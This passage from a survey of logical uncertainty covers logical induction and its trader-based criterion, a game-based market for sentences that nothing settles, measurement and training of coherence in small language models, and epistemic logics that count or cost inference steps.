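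A trader is a procedure that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at the agent's prices. For day *n* it outputs a list of sentences, each with a formula for the number of shares to buy, where a negative number means selling. The formulas may use all prices up to and including that day's, combined by addition, multiplication, taking a maximum and a restricted form of division. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can output its list and formulas for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*, which allows more computation time on later days.

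These operations make the number of shares vary continuously with the prices, and the theory depends on this. A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 0.5". If a trader could buy this sentence at every price below 0.5 and sell it at every other price, no price would stop the trader from trading. When the number of shares varies continuously, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must trade nothing at some price in between.

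### The criterion

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value its shares have in that world. Let *T*ₙ be everything the trader buys, sells, pays and receives on day *n*, and let *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) be the total value of its first *n* days in world *W*. The trader exploits the prices if the set

{ *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* ≥ 1 and *W* is plausible on day *n* }

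has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains do not.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, relative to the given deductive process. A sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose that an agent prices both φ and not-φ at 0.6. A trader sells it one share of each.

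| | φ is true | φ is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received for the two shares | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Owed on the share in φ | −1 | 0 |
| Owed on the share in not-φ | 0 | −1 |
| Net gain | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The trader gains 0.2 without knowing whether φ is true. One such sale is not exploitation, because the gain is bounded. But if the agent posts the same prices every day, the trader's gain after *n* days is 0.2*n*, which has no upper bound.

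A trader that sold one share of each every day regardless of price would lose 0.2 whenever both prices were 0.4. A safer trader sells *s* shares of each, where *s* is the amount by which the sum of the two prices exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. When both prices are 0.6, it sells 0.2 of a share of each and gains 0.04, and when both are 0.4, it sells nothing. Its gain on any day is *s*², so it never loses. For the agent to meet the criterion, the sum of *s*² over all days must be finite, so the two prices can add up to 1.2 on only finitely many days.

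Traders can also gain from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose that neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 0.2 and 10 of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

The criterion avoids Eells's objection to Hacking's equally ignorant bookmaker because it limits the bettors' computing time instead of their knowledge. It covers every polynomial-time strategy, including those nobody has thought of, so an agent with an exploitable pattern fails the criterion even if it hasn't noticed the pattern.

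### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial time limit. On day *n*, run the program for as long as its limit allows, and trade nothing if it has not produced a valid strategy by then. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in this list. Trader number *k* starts on day *k*, so only finitely many trade on any one day.
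2. **Cap their budgets.** Make a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget *b*. Shrink each copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than *b* in any plausible world, and stop it for good if the original trader's losses have reached *b*. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so one of its copies has a budget large enough never to interfere.
3. **Combine their orders.** Multiply the trades of trader *k*'s copy with budget *b* by 2^−(*k*+*b*), and add up the results for all copies. The combined trader can lose at most 2, which is the sum of *b* × 2^−(*k*+*b*) over all *k* and *b*. If any copy's gains are unlimited, so are the combined trader's, because the other copies can reduce them by no more than 2.
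4. **Find prices that leave it almost nothing to gain.** Choose the day's prices so that the combined trader's orders for that day gain at most 2^−*n*, however one marks the sentences true or false.

The last step is to show that such prices exist. Suppose we raise each price in a list by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number the trader would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 and sells only if it is already 0, so it can't profit from either trade.

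For instance, if the combined trader buys 1 − 2*p* shares of a single sentence at price *p*, the unchanged price is 0.5, where it buys nothing. If it buys one share whatever the price, the unchanged price is 1. An exact fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm tries one list of rational prices after another until one meets the 2^−*n* limit.

The combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 over all days, so it does not exploit the prices. By the third step, no efficiently computable trader does either.

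Proofs affect prices only through the budgets, because the price-setting step does not use the deductive process. When a proof of φ arrives, the worlds where φ is false stop being plausible. A copy that bought φ at a low price can then make larger bets because its worst case has improved, while a copy that sold φ has lost money in every world that remains plausible.

### What happens to the prices over time

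The first theorem is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit, written *P*∞(φ). If the price of φ did not converge, then for some *p* and some ε above 0, it would fall below *p* − ε and rise above *p* + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below *p* − ε and sell it when the price next rose above *p* + ε, gaining at least 2ε each time. Because it would never hold more than one share, its losses would be limited while its gains grew forever, which the criterion rules out. The full proof makes the trader continuous by having it buy and sell fractions of a share as the price approaches each threshold.

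The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems have a limit of 1, refutable sentences have a limit of 0, and the limit for a disjunction of mutually exclusive sentences is the sum of their limits. No program computes these limits, as the previous section showed, but the daily prices approach them. That alone would be a modest achievement, since a program that prices every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof, and at 1 afterwards, also gets the theorems right eventually. The more interesting results concern prices before proofs are found.

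**Provable patterns.** Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems, and suppose a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in *n*, however long the proofs are. Then *P*ₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day *n*, tends to 1. For example, suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. Let φₙ be the sentence that it does so on input *n*. Running the program proves each φₙ, but the proof might not reach the database until day 2^*n*. The price of φₙ on day *n* still approaches 1. If these prices kept dropping below 1 − ε, a trader could buy a share on one such day, wait for the proof, collect the gain and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

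**Frequencies.** Let ψₙ be the sentence "the digit of pi at position 10^*n* is even", so that ψ₁₀ concerns the ten-billionth digit. Each ψₙ is easy to write down but slow to settle by the standard methods. Suppose that half of these sentences are true in the long run, and that the same holds for every infinite selection, possibly with fractional weights, that a polynomial-time rule can make from them using past and current prices. It is a theorem that *P*ₙ(ψₙ) then tends to one half. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable in this way. If they are, a logical inductor cannot keep pricing these sentences at 0.99, which the earlier proposals allowed.

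**Calibration.** Take an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, each provable or refutable, and look at the infinitely many days on which *P*ₙ(φₙ) is between *a* and *b*. If the proportion of true sentences on those days settles down to a limit, the limit is between *a* and *b*. If the proportion never settles, it still returns again and again to values as close as one likes to some number in that range. (The exact statement gives reduced weight to prices near the ends of the range.)

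The second case matters because a sensible agent can have a terrible record for a long time. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on a digit that is too hard to compute. A credence of one half is sensible throughout, but by the end of a block of a billion true sentences, the agent has given one half to a billion truths. An agent can also easily fake calibration by giving 0.8 to some sentences it is sure of, to make up for errors elsewhere. A stronger theorem covers any infinite selection that an efficient rule can make from the price history. If the average gap between price and truth over that selection converges, it converges to 0.

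**Logical relations.** If, for each *n*, exactly one of *k* sentences is true, their prices on day *n* add up to nearly 1 for large *n*. If exactly three out of seven are true, the prices add up to nearly 3, even if nobody knows which three. If each *A*ₙ entails *B*ₙ, the price of *A*ₙ cannot keep exceeding the price of *B*ₙ by a fixed amount. This suggests an answer to the problem about chains of obvious steps. When a pattern of entailments is easy to list, prices must eventually conform to it, whether the proofs have one step or a billion, but prices need not conform to any single entailment by a particular day.

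If φ is neither provable nor refutable, *P*∞(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on, spending at most 1 in total while accumulating unlimited shares. Because φ is never refuted, those shares would always be valuable in some plausible world. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the price of the sentence expressing its consistency has a limit below 1. But for any computable function *f*, the price on day *n* of "there is no contradiction with a proof of *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" tends to 1.

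### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The language of arithmetic can describe computations, including the one that sets the prices, so the agent also has credences about its own credences. The prices of sentences of the form "the price of φₙ on day *n* is between *a* and *b*" tend to 1 when the sentences are clearly true and to 0 when they are clearly false. The price of the self-referential sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 0.8" tends to 0.8, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by betting on whether it is below 0.8.

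A further theorem concerns future beliefs. For a quantity *X* between 0 and 1, the agent's expected value *E*ₙ(*X*) is the average of its prices on day *n* for the *n* sentences "*X* > 0", "*X* > 1/*n*", and so on up to "*X* > (*n* − 1)/*n*". Let *f*(*n*) be a later day that a program can calculate in time polynomial in *f*(*n*), and let *X*ₙ be the price that φₙ will have on that day. For any efficiently listed φₙ,

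*P*ₙ(φₙ) − *E*ₙ(*X*ₙ) tends to 0.

The agent's credence today is therefore close to the average of the credences it expects to have later. If it knows that it will have computed a digit by day *f*(*n*), it expects its credence in a claim about that digit to be close to 0 or 1 by then. If the two outcomes seem equally likely, its credence now should be about one half. If it expected its credence to rise on average, it would already have a reason to raise it.

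By another theorem, the agent roughly trusts its later self. If it supposes that its later credence in φₙ will be above *p*, its present credence on that supposition is at least about *p*. The exact version replaces the sharp cutoff at *p* with a gradual one to handle self-referential sentences. For example, let φₙ be "my credence in this sentence on day *f*(*n*) will be below 0.5". If the later credence is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so on that supposition the agent should disagree with its later self.

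### Guarantees without deadlines

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from reasoning about unproved claims. They designed the algorithm to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bettors, and show that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important. But its guarantees concern infinite sequences, which is a problem for an agent that has to act on a particular day.

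One of their theorems shows that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if all its prices are changed on finitely many days. The agent could therefore price every sentence at 0 for the first billion days and still meet the criterion. The theorem about frequencies applies to the whole sequence ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, …, so it permits any price on day 10 for the ticket on ψ₁₀, the sentence about the ten-billionth digit.

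The algorithm's own early prices may be poor too. On day 10, at most the first ten traders in the list have had any influence. The algorithm also gives a price of 0 to every sentence the combined trader does not trade, so early on it prices almost every sentence and its negation at 0.

No general formula can tell the agent how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any ε, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ while also searching, with smaller and smaller values of ε, for a day after the calculated one on which the price was 1 − ε or lower. The first search would succeed if φ were a theorem. Otherwise the limiting price of φ would be below 1, and the second search would succeed. Together the searches would settle whether any sentence is a theorem,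 which no program can do. Better bounds may exist for restricted classes of sentences, but the paper does not supply useful ones.

The running time is just as discouraging. The traders only have to write down their strategies quickly, whereas the agent has to search through lists of prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hope it will guide practical methods, as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction has. His ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and no program can implement it, but many working methods also combine a range of predictors and reward the accurate ones. A logical inductor also doesn't choose which sentences to work on. Later sections cover the separate problems of using its prices to make decisions.

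### Betting on sentences that nothing settles

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that a logical inductor takes for granted the formal theory that supplies its proofs, and so cannot explain why anyone should trust Peano arithmetic. They would like the explanation to be that traders who rely on good theories make money. They also complain that the framework ignores how a general claim is related to its instances. The second complaint is partly unfair. If arithmetic proves that an instance implies a general claim, the prices eventually reflect that implication. But the prices cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition, which the earlier impossibility results rule out for any credences that a program can approach.

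Betting is easy when events will eventually settle the bet. "Bob will die" is verifiable, because if it is true we will eventually observe it, and "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable. Many claims are neither, because they combine the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Checking such a claim only for numbers up to *t* on day *t* can give the wrong answer every day. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false but holds within every finite range, so a bet on it would always appear to be winning. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule converges to the right answer for all sentences once four alternating quantifiers are allowed.

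They instead settle the bets with a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The owner of a share in "some number has property *F*" may choose a finite set of numbers and swap the share for one in "a number in this set has property *F*". For a share in "every number has property *F*", the opponent chooses the set, and the owner must accept a share in "all the numbers in this set have property *F*". Play continues until no quantifiers remain. A calculation or an observation then determines whether the share pays 1 or 0.

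Prices in this market also converge. If some program can win the game for a sentence against every program that plays the other side, the sentence's price tends to 1. If a program can win for the other side in the same way, the price tends to 0. Many sentences fall into neither group. One example is "for every program, there is a number of steps by which it stops if it ever stops". This is true and easy to prove, so a logical inductor's price for it tends to 1. In the game, however, the opponent picks a program and the owner has to name a sufficient number of steps. A program that always did this correctly could be used to determine which programs stop, which no program can do. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their theorem doesn't determine the price in such cases. They mention a version of the game in which one player can take back moves and a formal proof does amount to a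 winning strategy.

### Measuring incoherence in language models

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) makes the idea usable in a different way, by giving up the infinite future and limiting how many sentences a trader can bet on at once. It does this to measure the credences of language models. A trader of size *k* may bet on at most *k* related sentences, and may buy and sell no more than one share in total. Its guaranteed profit is its smallest profit across all logically possible cases. The model's exploitability at size *k* is the largest guaranteed profit any such trader can make.

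For credences *q*(φ) and *q*(not-φ), the answer is

|*q*(φ) + *q*(not-φ) − 1| / 2.

Two credences of 0.6 score 0.1 because the trader sells half a share of each instead of a whole one. The score also measures distance from coherence. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away. For a fixed *k*, a program can check all the permitted bets in polynomial time. Checking for complete coherence, with no limit on size, is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to verify.

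The main measurement covered four small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. Dragonevskiy built 600 groups of related statements, some about invented things and others about real things such as capitals, rivers and mountains. The groups tested negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity (if *A* is larger than *B* and *B* is larger than *C*, then *A* is larger than *C*), with conditionals added as an exploratory test. Each model answered in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Its credence was the probability it gave to an affirmative first token (a word or piece of a word), relative to the other permitted answers.

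Before the test, Dragonevskiy set a rule that the project would close if the median exploitability was below 0.05 for every model, and every model met that condition. The other two rows below come from an analysis made after seeing the results. They compare answers to the same question in the Russian yes/no format and the English true/false format.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
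| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median exploitability (planned measure) | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Mean profit between the two formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Statements with a profit above 0.25 | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

Under the scoring rule, a profit above 0.25 means the model's two credences in one statement differ by more than 0.5. The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but its median score was 0.428 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.482 for river lengths, out of a maximum of 0.5. These later findings suggest what to investigate next, but they don't overturn the result of the planned analysis.

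Dragonevskiy also offers a reason to expect disagreement between formats. In the example, two equally common authors write the training text. One always asserts φ, the other always denies it, and each has a characteristic style. If a style identifies its author with probability (1 + *r*)/2, a model that predicts the text perfectly has credence (1 + *r*)/2 in φ when the question comes in the first author's style and (1 − *r*)/2 when it comes in the second's. If these credences are treated as prices, a trader who buys one share of φ at the lower price and sells one at the higher gains *r* for certain. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about which author is writing, but argues that a user's choice of format is no evidence about φ. That seems right for a model meant to answer questions, though the profit then reflects the wrong training goal more than bad reasoning.

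A low score does not show that a model's credences are accurate. Credence 0.5 in every statement is coherent, and so is complete confidence in a consistent set of falsehoods. Almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were close to 0 or 1, and Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent coherence comes from overconfidence.

The same problem appeared when Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reduce the profit of traders of size 2. In the first experiment, two of the four training runs became coherent at the expense of accuracy, and their answers to questions that required chaining comparisons were no better than chance. The median negation score was 0.003, against 0.331 for models trained only on factual questions. A second experiment added a penalty for credences far from known facts. Over ten runs, the negation score averaged 0.0015, against 0.282 for the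 comparison group, and the profit between formats averaged 0.041, against 0.116. Factual accuracy was 84.8%, against 83.2%. Training with the factual penalty but no trader lowered the negation score to 0.118 but left the profit between formats at 0.137, so the improvement across formats came from penalizing the trader's profit.

Dragonevskiy predicted that training against traders of size 2 would not improve coherence on patterns that need three sentences. In the first experiment, the score for conjunction barely changed, from 0.070 before training to 0.069 after, as predicted. But in the second experiment, the mean score for transitivity fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while it rose to 0.020 in the comparison group. Limiting the size of the bets used in training therefore does not sharply limit which logical relations the trained model respects.

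## Knowledge counted in steps of inference

The price of a sentence in a logical induction market can be anywhere between 0 and 1 before a proof is found, but in the standard logics of knowledge an agent either knows a sentence or does not. The chain argument, which earlier raised credences one obvious step at a time, is therefore even simpler for knowledge. Several logicians have answered it by counting the steps of inference.

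### Why a single knowledge operator fails

Modus ponens is the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ ("φ implies ψ") to ψ. Suppose an agent's knowledge is closed under modus ponens, so that it knows the conclusion whenever it knows both premises. If it knows *p*₁ and the 999 conditionals from *p*₁ → *p*₂ to *p*₉₉₉ → *p*₁₀₀₀, then it knows *p*₂. It therefore also knows *p*₃, and after 999 steps it knows *p*₁₀₀₀. The closure principle covers only one step, but it applies to sentences the agent has just inferred as well as to those it already knew, so it applies again after each step.

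The same thing happens with any other set of rules, as Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. An agent that believes the premises of a derivation and everything one step away from its beliefs must also believe the last line. If the rules are complete for classical logic, the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. A weaker logic doesn't help much. An agent whose beliefs are closed under a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, still has to believe everything that follows in that logic. A program that generates classical proofs also runs out of time, even though it reasons in classical logic.

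If we give up closure altogether, an agent may know "*p* and *q*" but be unable to infer *p*. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, therefore sets two requirements. An agent's knowledge should not be closed under any non-trivial rule. But if the agent knows the premises of a valid inference and knows the rule, it should be able to infer the conclusion, given enough resources. (Rasmussen is the same person as Skipper in Bjerring and Skipper.)

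A number attached to the operator makes room for both. Let *K*ₙφ mean that the agent can come to know φ using at most *n* steps of inference. The law for modus ponens becomes

(*K*ₘφ ∧ *K*ₙ(φ → ψ)) → *K*ₘ₊ₙ₊₁ψ.

If the agent starts out knowing *p*₁ and all the conditionals, it knows *p*₂ at index 1, *p*₃ at index 2 and *p*₁₀₀₀ at index 999. An agent that can take only ten steps reaches *p*₁₁. One can apply the law any number of times, but each application raises the index, so no fixed *K*ₙ is closed under the rule.

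### Knowledge after enough thought

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Duc presents an early system of this kind that uses no numbers. He takes accepting a rule such as modus ponens to mean being able to perform the inference, which is a mental action. The agent knows the conclusion only after performing it. *Explicit knowledge and reasoning actions* treats logical axioms the same way, as rules without premises, so an agent has to perform a mental action before it knows even an axiom.

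Duc adds two operators to the language. ⟨F⟩φ means that φ is true after some course of thought, and [F]φ means that φ is true after any course of thought, where a course of thought is one or more inferences of any kind. His main axioms, for a single agent, are:

- *K*φ ∧ *K*(φ → ψ) → ⟨F⟩*K*ψ
- *K*φ → [F]*K*φ
- ⟨F⟩*K*φ, whenever φ is one of the axioms of propositional logic

The second axiom prevents the agent from forgetting a premise halfway through a proof. Duc restricts it to sentences about the world and positive statements about knowledge. Without this restriction, an agent that knew "I don't know ψ" would have to still know it after inferring ψ.

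This system proves none of the usual closure principles, not even that an agent that knows "φ and ψ" knows φ. Yet it proves ⟨F⟩*K*φ for every theorem φ of propositional logic, so Duc's agent can eventually come to know any such theorem, even if it doesn't know it now. Because ⟨F⟩ works just like "at some future time", it applies equally to a theorem one step away and to one whose shortest proof has a billion steps. It therefore can't express that the agent can reach the first today but not the second.

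### Naming and pricing each step

Rasmussen replaces Duc's operator with one for each inference rule, labelled with a cost, which he suggests thinking of as the time the inference takes. ⟨MP⟩^μ φ means that φ is true after some application of modus ponens at cost μ. This allows agents that have some rules and lack others, which Duc's system does not. The axiom for modus ponens is, in its simplest form,

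*K*φ ∧ *K*(φ → ψ) → ⟨MP⟩^μ (*K*φ ∧ *K*(φ → ψ) ∧ *K*ψ),

and every other rule has an axiom of the same shape.

Suppose Ann hears that it is false that her train is not late. Let *p* be "the train is late" and *q* be "Ann will miss the meeting", and write ¬ for "not". She knows ¬¬*p* and *p* → *q*. Her rules are double negation (from ¬¬φ to φ), modus ponens, and conjunction introduction (from φ and ψ to φ ∧ ψ), with costs ν, μ and κ.

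| Sentence | How Ann reaches it | Lowest index | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¬¬*p* | already known | 0 | 0 |
| *p* → *q* | already known | 0 | 0 |
| *p* | double negation | 1 | ν |
| *q* | modus ponens | 2 | ν + μ |
| *p* ∧ *q* | conjunction introduction | 3 | ν + μ + κ |

Ann can't derive *p* ∧ *q* in fewer steps with these rules, because she needs *p* to derive *q*, and needs both to derive their conjunction. Rasmussen proves the corresponding theorem, *K*¬¬*p* ∧ *K*(*p* → *q*) → ⟨DN⟩^ν ⟨MP⟩^μ ⟨CI⟩^κ *K*(*p* ∧ *q*).

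Rasmussen leaves the semantics for later work, and Smets and Solaki, in *The effort of reasoning*, object that without a semantics he has no principled way to defend his choice of axioms. The axiom for modus ponens supports their objection. In its full form, it carries over anything else that was true before the inference. If Ann did not know *q* before the inference, the axiom implies that afterward she both knows *q* and doesn't know it. Another axiom, about successive inferences, has the same fault. The fix is to carry over only plain facts and positive statements about knowledge, as Duc did, and the derivation in the table needs nothing more.

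### Worlds that gain sentences

Bjerring and Skipper give a semantics for belief rather than knowledge. Their language has an operator *B* for belief and an operator ⟨*n*⟩ for each whole number *n*. The formula ⟨*n*⟩*B*φ means that the agent believes φ after some chain of at most *n* reasoning steps, each using a rule from a fixed list *R*.

Like their theory of credences, described earlier, the model uses impossible worlds as well as possible ones. Every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences is an impossible world, in which only those sentences are true. The truth conditions are as follows:

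- *B*φ is true if φ is true in every world, possible or impossible, that the agent has not ruled out.
- An *n*-expansion of an impossible world contains everything in that world, and adds only sentences that the rules can derive from it in at most *n* steps. A possible world has no expansion except itself.
- ⟨*n*⟩*B*φ is true if each world the agent has not ruled out has an *n*-expansion in which φ is true.

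Suppose Ann's beliefs are exactly ¬¬*p* and *p* → *q*, and that one of her worlds contains only these two sentences. Then she does not believe *p*. One of that world's 1-expansions adds *p*, and one of its 3-expansions adds *p*, *q* and *p* ∧ *q*. If all her worlds contain the two premises, ⟨3⟩*B*(*p* ∧ *q*) is true. ⟨2⟩*B*(*p* ∧ *q*) is false, because deriving the conjunction from the two premises alone takes more than two steps.

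The main theorem generalizes the law for *K*ₙ. If ψ can be derived from φ₁, …, φₖ in *n* steps, and the agent can believe each φᵢ after *m*ᵢ steps, then it can believe ψ after *m*₁ + … + *m*ₖ + *n* steps. For Ann's conjunction this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, although the table lists 3, because the sum counts the double negation step twice, once for *p* and again for *q*, which depends on *p*. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the lowest index, which can be well above the true value when many lines of a proof share their early steps.

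The truth condition can also err in the other direction. Suppose Ann has only two worlds left, one containing *a* and *a* → *c*, the other containing *b* and *b* → *c*. One application of modus ponens in each world adds *c*, so ⟨1⟩*B**c* is true. But she believes neither *a* nor *b*, and no single inference from her beliefs leads to *c*. In effect she has reasoned by cases without the case split being counted as a step. The theory in the next section counts exactly those splits.

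Mark Jago, who also uses impossible worlds, responds to the collapse differently. He accepts that any agent that isn't omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of what it knows, but holds that it is never determinate which one, much as no particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap. Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple machine that believes only *p*₁ and the conditionals *p*₁ → *p*₂, *p*₂ → *p*₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is *p*₂, so if the machine must be missing one, it is determinate which one it is missing. Jago's vagueness is plausible enough for people, but not for a program whose memory can be read.

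### The choice of rules

These indexes depend on the list of rules. If Ann had a single rule leading from ¬¬φ and φ → ψ to φ ∧ ψ, the last line of the table would have index 1 instead of 3. One can turn any derivation into a rule this way. Removing rules can leave a consequence with no index. In an example from Bjerring and Skipper, an agent has only modus tollens, the rule that leads from φ → ψ and ¬ψ to ¬φ. From *p* → *q* and ¬*q* it can infer ¬*p* and nothing else, however many steps it takes.

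Duc considered having an operator for each inference rule but decided against it, partly because the same logic has many equivalent sets of axioms and rules, which makes any choice of basic steps arbitrary.

Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave both *R* and *n* open. An experienced logician may find it trivial that ¬*q* → ¬*p* entails ¬(*p* ∧ ¬*q*), while a first-year student has to work it out, and different choices of *R* and *n* can describe the two. This works well for a theorem prover, whose rules are in its code. It is less helpful with people, because nobody has a list of their rules, and Rasmussen leaves open how far people reason by rules at all.

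The dependence has a limit, at least for rules that lead directly from premises to a conclusion. Suppose that five steps under one list of rules are always enough to replace any single step under a second list. A conclusion that is a billion steps away under the first list is then at least 200 million steps away under the second. So a change of rules will not reduce a very long calculation to ten steps unless some of the new rules each replace an enormous number of old steps. But it can easily turn three steps into one, and these theories separate trivial from non-trivial consequences at small numbers of steps.

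### Steps that cost different amounts

Counting every inference as one step also ignores how hard each one is. Smets and Solaki cite experiments in which people do worse with modus tollens than with modus ponens. They add that Bjerring and Skipper's theory does not make clear what determines *n* or what stops the reasoning after *n* steps.

In their own model, the agent has a stock of each resource, such as time and memory, and applying any rule uses up some of each. For a rule ρ, ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if the agent has the rule, has enough of each resource to apply it, and φ is true after the agent applies it and the resources used are subtracted. The agent stops reasoning when it lacks the resources for the next step.

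They apply this to the muddy children puzzle. Two children, *a* and *b*, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no. Child *a* should now reason that if she were clean, *b* would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. This takes two inferences. She first turns "if I am not muddy, *b* does not answer no" into "if *b* answers no, I am muddy", and then applies modus ponens.

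Smets and Solaki give a child in the muddy children puzzle 5 units of time and 7 of memory. Taking the contrapositive of the conditional uses 5 units of time and 2 of memory, and modus ponens needs 2 of each. After the first inference she has 5 units of memory left but no time, so she never concludes that she is muddy. A plain step count would put the conclusion at index 2 without showing that she fails because she runs out of time.

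The model also removes a world when applying a rule would produce an explicit contradiction in it. Skipper and Bjerring's treatment of the digit of pi lacked this step, so it kept a world containing "the digit is not even" after the digit was calculated to be even.

The effort figures in the example are made up. Smets and Solaki acknowledge that the evidence so far supports ranking rules by difficulty but not assigning precise figures. In their model, modus ponens can take more effort when the sentences are more complex, but they leave how much more to later work.

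### Whether the agent will find the steps

If ⟨3⟩*B*(*p* ∧ *q*) is true, three suitable steps exist, but Ann may not take them. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, argues that the length of a derivation is therefore a poor measure of how easy its conclusion is to reach. A short derivation can be very hard to find because there are so many possible steps to try. With conjunction introduction as her only rule and 100 known sentences, Ann has 10,000 possible first steps and about a trillion ways of taking three. But a conclusion with a long derivation can be easy to reach if she has it stored in memory.

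In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets use separate tests for whether short proofs exist and whether proofs can be found quickly. Both tests cover every valid statement that some sentence *F* is known. A system passes the first if *F* always has a proof whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the statement. It passes the second if some program always finds a proof of *F* in polynomial time. They call a system logically omniscient if it fails the test being applied, because it credits the agent with knowledge that the agent could not feasibly back up.

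The standard logics of knowledge fail the first test unless every propositional tautology has a short proof in some system (in the terms of complexity theory, unless NP = coNP). They fail the second unless a program can always find such proofs quickly (P = NP). The statement "*F* is known" is only one symbol longer than *F*, so it gives no information about how to prove *F*. Artemov and Kuznets contrast these logics with justification logics, which pass both tests. In a justification logic, a knowledge statement has the form *t*:*F*, where the term *t* records the reasons for *F*. A term for a conclusion reached by modus ponens contains the terms for both premises, so the statement gets longer as the reasoning does, and the term guides the search for a proof. Both tests still depend on the proof system, so the problem of choosing rules remains.

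Bjerring and Skipper answer the worry about search by saying that a question directs the agent's attention. An agent may believe that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, without having inferred that the streets are wet. Asking whether the streets are wet prompts the inference, and the agent immediately says yes. Soysal replies that nothing in the model guarantees this, because the agent might try other inferences first or never think of modus ponens. She grants that a model related to Smets and Solaki's could avoid the objection for single steps of inference, if the rules "available" to an agent are those it would promptly apply when asked.

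The alternative is to start from the agent's own procedure. In the algorithmic models that Halpern and Pucella survey, the agent has an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any sentence. The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. But an algorithm that always returns "?" is also sound, and the basic definition doesn't limit how long the algorithm may take. Duc later added a time limit, using an operator which means that the agent, if asked about φ, can reliably derive "yes" within *n* units of time.

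On Soysal's account, an agent believes φ if its algorithm would answer "Yes" within a threshold of a few seconds, and knows φ if that answer is also correct. She keeps the impossible worlds but counts a world as open to the agent only if it fits everything the agent can compute that quickly. Someone who has never thought about 38,624 already knows that it isn't prime, because a glance at the last digit is enough, but someone who would need three weeks to check 38,629 neither knows nor believes that it is prime. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, use chess to show that computation matters rather than the amount of information. It takes about 133 bits to specify a position and only 1 bit to specify whether there is a forced checkmate, yet players can read off the position and often cannot find the mate.

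The collapse does not return, because times add up as steps do. Soysal suggests that if a competent agent takes *i* units of time to confirm φ and *j* to confirm ψ, it should take at most *i* + *j* plus a small amount to confirm "φ and ψ". When *i* and *j* are both close to the threshold, the agent can know φ and know ψ without knowing "φ and ψ".

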